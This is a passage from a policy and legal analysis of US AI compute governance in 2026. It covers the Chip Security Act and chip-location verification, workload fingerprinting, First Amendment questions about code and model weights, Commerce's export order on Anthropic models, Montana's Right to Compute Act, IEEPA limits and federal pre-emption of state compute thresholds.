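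Its supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that their Act would be in the Senate manager's amendment, a package of changes prepared by the senators in charge of the bill. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's bill a week earlier.

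In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) described the Act as already part of the Senate's version. This probably refers to a draft that the full Senate had not passed, because on 15 October Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) was still comparing the House bill with one that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved.

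The Act's prospects improved sharply on 3 December. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include it in the final defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to include it. The final text was not yet public, so it may differ from the June version. The Chip Security Act was not law in early December 2026, because both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it.

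### Smuggling, cost and trust

Supporters argue that the existing controls are too easy to evade. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. In March 2026, a week before the committee vote, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast argues that a country exporting such chips needs confidence that the Chinese military will not get them.

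In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied that there was any evidence of chip diversion. By October 2026 the company was describing the diversion that authorities and journalists had found as insignificant compared with China's existing computing capacity, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), a Spanish-language account of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*.

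The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had assured him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

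Nvidia's own software weakens the objection that location checks are not feasible. In December 2025 the company presented an optional tool that estimates a chip's location from communication delays. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported on 30 November 2026 that Nvidia would require some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI to use this tool, called Fleet Intelligence, and that it covered more than 100,000 chips. That is a small share of the AI chips in use, and extending the tool to older chips and unwilling customers may still be difficult.

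The objections about security and trust are stronger. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that the mechanisms could create new vulnerabilities. Any code that answers outside messages gives attackers another target, and a flaw in it could affect a very large number of chips. However, a location check needs only a signed reply, not access to the customer's data, and TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that security specialists think companies can build it without compromising confidentiality. The risk depends largely on how narrowly engineers design the code and who runs the servers.

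China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States backdoor access to secure systems, and Nvidia denies that they could. The June version would give the regulator more reason for concern because it covers exports to every foreign country. H200s that BIS licensed for a data centre in Shanghai would need a mechanism, so the Chinese owner might have to accept audits or respond to a server that American officials trust.

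The industry also fears losing customers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former member of Congress, compares the Act with a 1998 law that put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites without American parts, and the author, who voted for the law, now thinks it damaged the American satellite industry. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

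The comparison fits the Chip Security Act less well than the two measures Congress is considering alongside it, because those would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. A location check costs little and leaves lawful sales in place. It could still deter a foreign government or company that doesn't want Washington to know where its chips are, though the size of that effect is unknown.

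### Where a chip is and what it is doing

A chip gives a landmark server the same reply whether it is idle, forecasting the weather or training a model for cyberattacks. The check also cannot identify the customer. If a Norwegian data centre rents 800 H100s to a Chinese developer, every chip will pass a location check in Norway, even though the rental is large enough to need a licence under the November 2026 rule.

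Location checks are also too imprecise for some of the licences they would support. Even a reply within one millisecond shows only that the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. This may be enough to show that a chip in Malaysia has not gone to China, but not that a chip in Shanghai is at an approved company rather than a military laboratory across the city.

Avellar and Grunewald assess ten verification methods that they think are feasible within about a year. Only two concern what people use chips for, and neither examines the calculations the chips perform. One compares a customer's declared use with its known line of business, and they rate its effectiveness as low. The other audits how much computing capacity a cloud provider supplies to each customer, and they rate its effectiveness as medium.

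Research on workload verification aims to fill this gap. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a hash, a short number calculated from the weights they are processing. Changing the weights changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. The developer would keep a record of the training run, including its data, code and intermediate weights. An inspector would read the hashes from a sample of chips and ask the developer to match each one to a declared run. The inspector could also repeat short stretches of the training to test whether the record was genuine.

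A system that records fingerprints of a model's weights would provide evidence that a location check cannot. Training changes the weights and inference does not, so a series of fingerprints could help distinguish the two. An inspector could also check the compute totals that developers now calculate and declare themselves under the AI Act and the state laws. A fingerprint with no matching record would suggest that the developer had not disclosed a run.

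The practical obstacles are considerable. Inspectors would need some access to training data and methods that developers treat as trade secrets. Chips can round numbers slightly differently, so even if a developer reports its training honestly, repeating it may not produce exactly the same weights. The system would work only if it covered most of the chips capable of large training runs, including those that companies have already installed. Finding out whether a model is dangerous would still require testing, even with a perfect record of how the developer trained it.

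Some proposals would go further and have the chip enforce the rule. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* considers chips that determine their own location and restrict their operation in areas subject to export controls. The June version does not require this geofencing. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor and require each processor to verify its licence before connecting. Officials could then stop diverted chips from working by withholding the licence, but a licensed chip could still run any model.

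## Speech rights, rights to compute and limits on emergency powers

American officials can regulate chips without raising a question that any rule about model weights raises, which is whether the government is restricting speech. The US First Amendment forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech, and software developers have used it against export controls since the 1990s. Few people would consider a chip such as the H100 to be speech, so a government that wants to slow the spread of AI has a legal reason, as well as practical ones, to regulate hardware. That reason is strong for exports to foreign buyers but weaker for limits on computing inside the United States, and Montana now protects the private use of computers by statute.

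### When source code counts as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get a licence before publishing the code, and the State Department refused to grant one. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable version of a program, to state their ideas precisely and check one another's work. It did not decide whether the same was true of object code, the version that a computer runs. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the rehearing never happened because the government let Bernstein publish.

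Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Because code also makes machines do things, the court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a restriction serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden much more speech than necessary. The court did not decide whether the export rules Junger challenged met this test.

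*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that source code and object code can be speech when a programmer could learn something from them. It still upheld the ban on posting the program, because Congress had targeted the program's ability to unlock discs, not the information it conveyed. Of the three challengers, only Bernstein won a ruling against the government on the merits, and that ruling no longer has legal force.

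### Applying the cases to weights

The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey and Delaware, re-examined these precedents in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed residents files that program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed, which publishes such files, argued that all code is speech. Judge Cheryl Krause held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. She rejected the comparison between code and musical scores because a score has no purely functional use, whereas a program can carry out a task without anyone reading it. Under the ruling, judges must consider the technical form of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code conveys. The company lost because its complaint did not describe the files well enough for the judges to apply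 these criteria.

In September 2026 a federal judge in Delaware upheld a similar ban on sharing gun files because the plaintiffs had not shown that the code was expressive, according to CoastTV's *Federal judge strikes down Delaware ghost gun restrictions as unconstitutional*. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code without any further sign of expression. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) then listed no decision on whether to hear the case.

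Model weights do badly under the Third Circuit's criteria. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, had already argued that weights work as instructions to a machine. Even a skilled engineer learns almost nothing by reading a model's billions of weights, while a few lines of source code for a small network are easy to follow. The UK Supreme Court also views a neural network as a set of instructions for a computer, which is consistent with Rozenshtein's argument, although the court was interpreting a patent statute.

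The opposing argument, that weights are protected speech, relies partly on *Corley*, which extended protection to object code that can inform a programmer. Researchers analyse weights to learn how models represent facts, though they need software to do it. Supporters of protection can also call weights scientific data and cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the US Supreme Court wrote that creating and disseminating information is speech. The Third Circuit read that remark narrowly because it was not necessary to the decision. It compared functional code to aeronautical charts, which convey information but have been treated by judges as technical products, like a compass.

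The research argument is the strongest of these, but it protects only particular uses of the weights file. Under the Third Circuit's approach, the First Amendment might cover weights that a university publishes for other scientists to study, but not the same weights when a company supplies them to run a customer service program. Rozenshtein also accepts that someone might publish weights as a protest against regulation, but he thinks the government could still win such a case under a test much like the one in *Junger*. In a separate article, Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, several writers who disagreed about the merits of California's SB 1047 agreed that the speech objection to it was weak.

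If weights are speech, the kind of licence the Diffusion Rule required would be a prior restraint, which American judges rarely allow. The risk of being struck down on that ground helps explain why the rule did not cover published weights. Chip sellers could not raise the same objection to a limit on chips, because they are shipping equipment.

### Rulings on AI models in 2025 and 2026

No American court appears to have decided whether a model's weights are speech. The nearest ruling concerned a model's answers. In the Character Technologies case, in May 2025, Judge Conway declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech because the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". According to Weisburd, in *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?*, Conway drew on an opinion in which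 Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether a decision that people delegate to an AI still expresses a human choice. The case settled in January 2026 without resolving the question.

TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that without First Amendment protection, the government could dictate what chatbots may and must say. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs* reaches a similar conclusion from a Supreme Court case about video games, which held that the First Amendment protects works that communicate ideas, even in a new medium. The danger TechFreedom describes is serious, but judges could guard against it without giving chatbots rights of their own, because users have an established right to receive information and developers make choices about what their models will output.

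In another ruling, in August 2026, Judge Rita Lin found that Trump administration officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude model for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had responded by ordering agencies to stop using Claude and declaring the company a supply chain risk. The ruling protected public statements by Anthropic and its chief executive and did not involve the model's weights. Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* notes that a separate case over the supply chain designation was pending in the appeals court in Washington, which had earlier refused to suspend the designation.

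### An export order aimed at models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped relying on hardware and regulated two models directly. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already limited its Mythos 5 model to the US government and a few dozen trusted organisations because it judged the model too dangerous for general release. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, could access its Mythos or Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that another company had warned officials about a way around the models' safeguards, which could give users access to the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks.

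Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5.

Mayer Brown calls the order unprecedented, partly because BIS had for years advised that using software remotely is not an export. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein, argues that the order raises the same constitutional concerns as the old encryption controls.

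The comparison is only partly right, because Bernstein wanted to publish his code, while Anthropic keeps its weights secret and sells its models' answers. American users, who lost a tool for writing and research because of a rule about foreigners, have a more convincing complaint. The government could reply that it had not ordered Anthropic to shut them out, but that reply is not very persuasive if the company had no other practical way to comply.

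### Whether a limit on chips can burden speech

*Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) gives good support to the claim that hardware rules raise no speech question. Officials in New York State had moved to close a bookshop where prostitution took place, and the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not apply because the reason for the closure had nothing to do with selling books. A limit on chips that applies equally to weather forecasting, drug design and chatbots looks similar.

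But the Court has also protected the physical means of speaking. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), it struck down a special tax on paper and ink that fell almost entirely on a few large newspapers. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), it struck down a permit system for newspaper racks on city property because the system gave the mayor enough discretion to punish critical papers. Like chips, paper, ink and newspaper racks are not themselves speech. *Arcara* left room for such cases by distinguishing general laws from those that single out people engaged in expression.

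A company that trains language models could argue that it needs advanced chips as a newspaper needs newsprint. EFF claims more broadly that freedom of expression "requires access to these tools". Rozenshtein denies that weights are speech, but concedes that a restriction that stopped people from using a model might violate their rights, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because its object code is unprotected. He adds that most people use models in the cloud and don't need the weights. But they still need someone to have the chips, so his concession matters more for hardware than for weights.

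The strength of a speech challenge to compute controls depends largely on whom the controls burden. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A Chinese developer that cannot buy H100s therefore has no speech claim in an American court, and Nvidia's interest in selling them is commercial. The November 2026 rule on data centres distinguishes between uses, since its exception for recommender systems does not cover programs that generate text or images. If a similar rule applied to American customers, they could plausibly argue that it singled out expression.

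A domestic licence would also be riskier than an export licence. Representative Foster's planned bill would require a licence to operate an advanced processor. The speech objection would be weak if the licence depended only on a fixed fact, such as whether the chip had been reported stolen, but *Lakewood* would be a serious obstacle if officials could refuse the licence because they disliked a developer's models.

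A compute threshold doesn't answer a speech objection, because the objection is to what a law requires, whatever test decides who must comply. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and reports, and American law limits the government's power to make companies speak. The duty to publish would raise the same issue if it depended on revenue instead of a threshold of 10^26 operations.

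### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Some legislators want protection that does not depend on whether computing is speech. According to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), Montana's governor signed the state's Right to Compute Act on 16 April 2025. Its central section, Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025), requires government actions that restrict people's freedom to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes" to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This is close to strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law, which judges normally apply when the government restricts speech because of its content.

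The section also mentions infringement of citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression. Its grammar leaves unclear whether a challenger must first prove that a restriction infringes one of these rights, or whether the legislature has already decided that every such restriction does. The findings in Montana Legislature's *Legislative findings* (2025) support the second reading, which favours the challenger. They apply the test to "any restrictions" on private computing and find that the state constitution's protection of property and expression includes a right to own and use computers.

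The Montana Legislature's *Definitions* (2025) defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means cannot achieve. The Mackinac Center's *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, which supports such laws, quotes the Montana test as requiring an interest "in public health or safety". The enacted section does not contain those words, so the state could also rely on other interests, such as preventing fraud.

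If Montana required a permit for any training run above 10^26 operations, the state would have to show that no milder measure, such as testing the finished model, would work. It would also have to defend a threshold that misses some models as capable as those it covers. A cap on the number of chips a company may own would face the same difficulty. But a duty to report safety incidents may not restrict the use of computers at all, so Montana could probably copy much of SB 53.

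The words "for lawful purposes" could weaken the Act. If the legislature made unlicensed training a crime, the state might argue that the training no longer had a lawful purpose. A judge would probably reject this argument, because it would exempt any ban from the Act. The legislature could more simply pass an exception, since one ordinary statute cannot stop it from passing another. An amendment to a state constitution would be harder to override, and the Mackinac Center reports that some New Hampshire legislators have proposed one.

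The Mackinac Center also described bills in New Hampshire, Ohio and South Carolina in 2026. Ohio's had received four committee hearings, New Hampshire's had received one, and South Carolina's was still in committee. No known court ruling applies Montana's test. None of these measures would affect export controls or the Chip Security Act, because a state cannot limit federal power.

### Information and emergency powers

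Presidents have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) as the legal basis for some AI controls. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Trump's 2021 order on identifying cloud customers relied on IEEPA, as did the Biden order that led to the Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI companies. The Diffusion Rule also listed IEEPA as legal authority, along with the 2018 export control statute.

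Congress added an exemption to IEEPA in 1988 and broadened it in 1994. The president may not use the statute to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials in any format or medium, such as publications, films, photographs, compact discs and news feeds. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog compares the exemption with the rule that published software falls outside the EAR, and traces both to the First Amendment value of free access to information.

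Published weights have a reasonable claim to the exemption for informational materials in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). They are a finished file that anyone can download. The exemption covers compact discs, and a disc that holds only numbers is still a compact disc. The main objection is that weights are a tool rather than a message, which is also an argument against treating them as speech. The Treasury's sanctions rules for Iran, for example, exclude software that is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) from the exemption. Published weights are not subject to the EAR, so that exclusion would not apply to them. Unpublished weights that a developer sends to one foreign customer have a weaker claim.

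A chip is not information. The exemption protects a disc because of the information recorded on it, whereas an H100 leaves the factory without a model. A chip with a model's weights built into its circuits would be a harder case. The Treasury's Iran rules also deny the exemption to goods used for transmitting data, which suggests that officials would treat computing equipment the same way.

IEEPA's bar on indirectly regulating informational materials could still be an obstacle to controls on computing services. In 2020 the Commerce Department used IEEPA to prohibit companies from carrying TikTok in app stores or hosting its traffic. The government argued that it was regulating business transactions between companies, not videos, but two federal judges blocked the measures, finding that they indirectly regulated the exchange of informational materials. Those rulings would be a strong precedent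 against using IEEPA to stop American companies from hosting a published Chinese model. The argument against a ban on selling chips would probably be weaker, because such a ban is further removed from any particular file, and because exempting every machine that handles information would prevent the president from embargoing a printing press or a laptop.

The exemption limits only IEEPA. The main chip controls now rest on the 2018 export control statute, so a court could not strike them down because of the exemption alone.

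### What *Learning Resources* changes

President Trump also used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the statute does not permit this. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of property. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that those words "cannot bear such weight" and noted that no earlier president had read the statute that way, as SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026) reports. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains that the ruling separates the power to regulate trade from the power to tax it, which the Constitution gives to Congress.

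A tariff on imported AI chips would therefore need authority from another statute. The president could still use IEEPA to ban chip exports in an emergency, because it expressly covers exports in which a foreigner has an interest. The decision also does not prevent an order against renting computing power to foreign companies, since the statute covers transactions and the Treasury has long treated contracts and services as property.

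The ruling may help companies challenge more inventive uses of IEEPA. In one part of his opinion, Roberts reasoned that Congress must speak clearly before a president can claim so large a power, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part, so it is not binding. A majority did agree on the narrower point that a broad verb does not grant every related power. A company could cite that point against an order that claimed to regulate all large training runs as a foreign threat. Such an order would also have a more basic defect, because IEEPA requires a foreign interest, and there is none when an American company trains a model on its own chips with no foreign customer or investor.

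### Federal pre-emption of state compute thresholds

Congress may also override the state frontier laws. Federal law pre-empts conflicting state law, but a president cannot pre-empt state law by order alone. Executive Order 14365, the December 2025 order against state AI laws, therefore relied on lawsuits and on withholding some broadband funding. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November 2026 that the administration's attempts at pre-emption still consisted of this order, a policy framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement. Colorado rewrote its AI law, which did not depend on training compute, before any court ruled on the suits against it.

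Plaintiffs might argue that California's SB 53 burdens interstate commerce because it applies to models trained in other states. *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) makes that argument difficult. The Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of those pigs.

Legislation is the greater threat to the compute thresholds. In March 2026 the White House proposed that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The draft Great American AI Act followed this approach in June. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI systems but let them regulate how people use them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption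 Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Duties triggered by training compute fall on developers, so the draft would threaten the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois but spare most rules on particular uses. It adopted the states' compute threshold, so the trigger would survive in federal law.

Industry's main argument for a national law is that differing state definitions are costly for companies. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, made that argument at a December debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The argument is weaker for compute thresholds, because the three states' definitions are nearly identical.

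The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only state laws that are less stringent than the Act. The bill had not passed by early December, so the state thresholds remained in force. If it passes, someone will have to decide what "less stringent" means for a compute threshold. For example, a state could lower its threshold to 10^25 operations, and so cover more models, but impose weaker duties on each developer.
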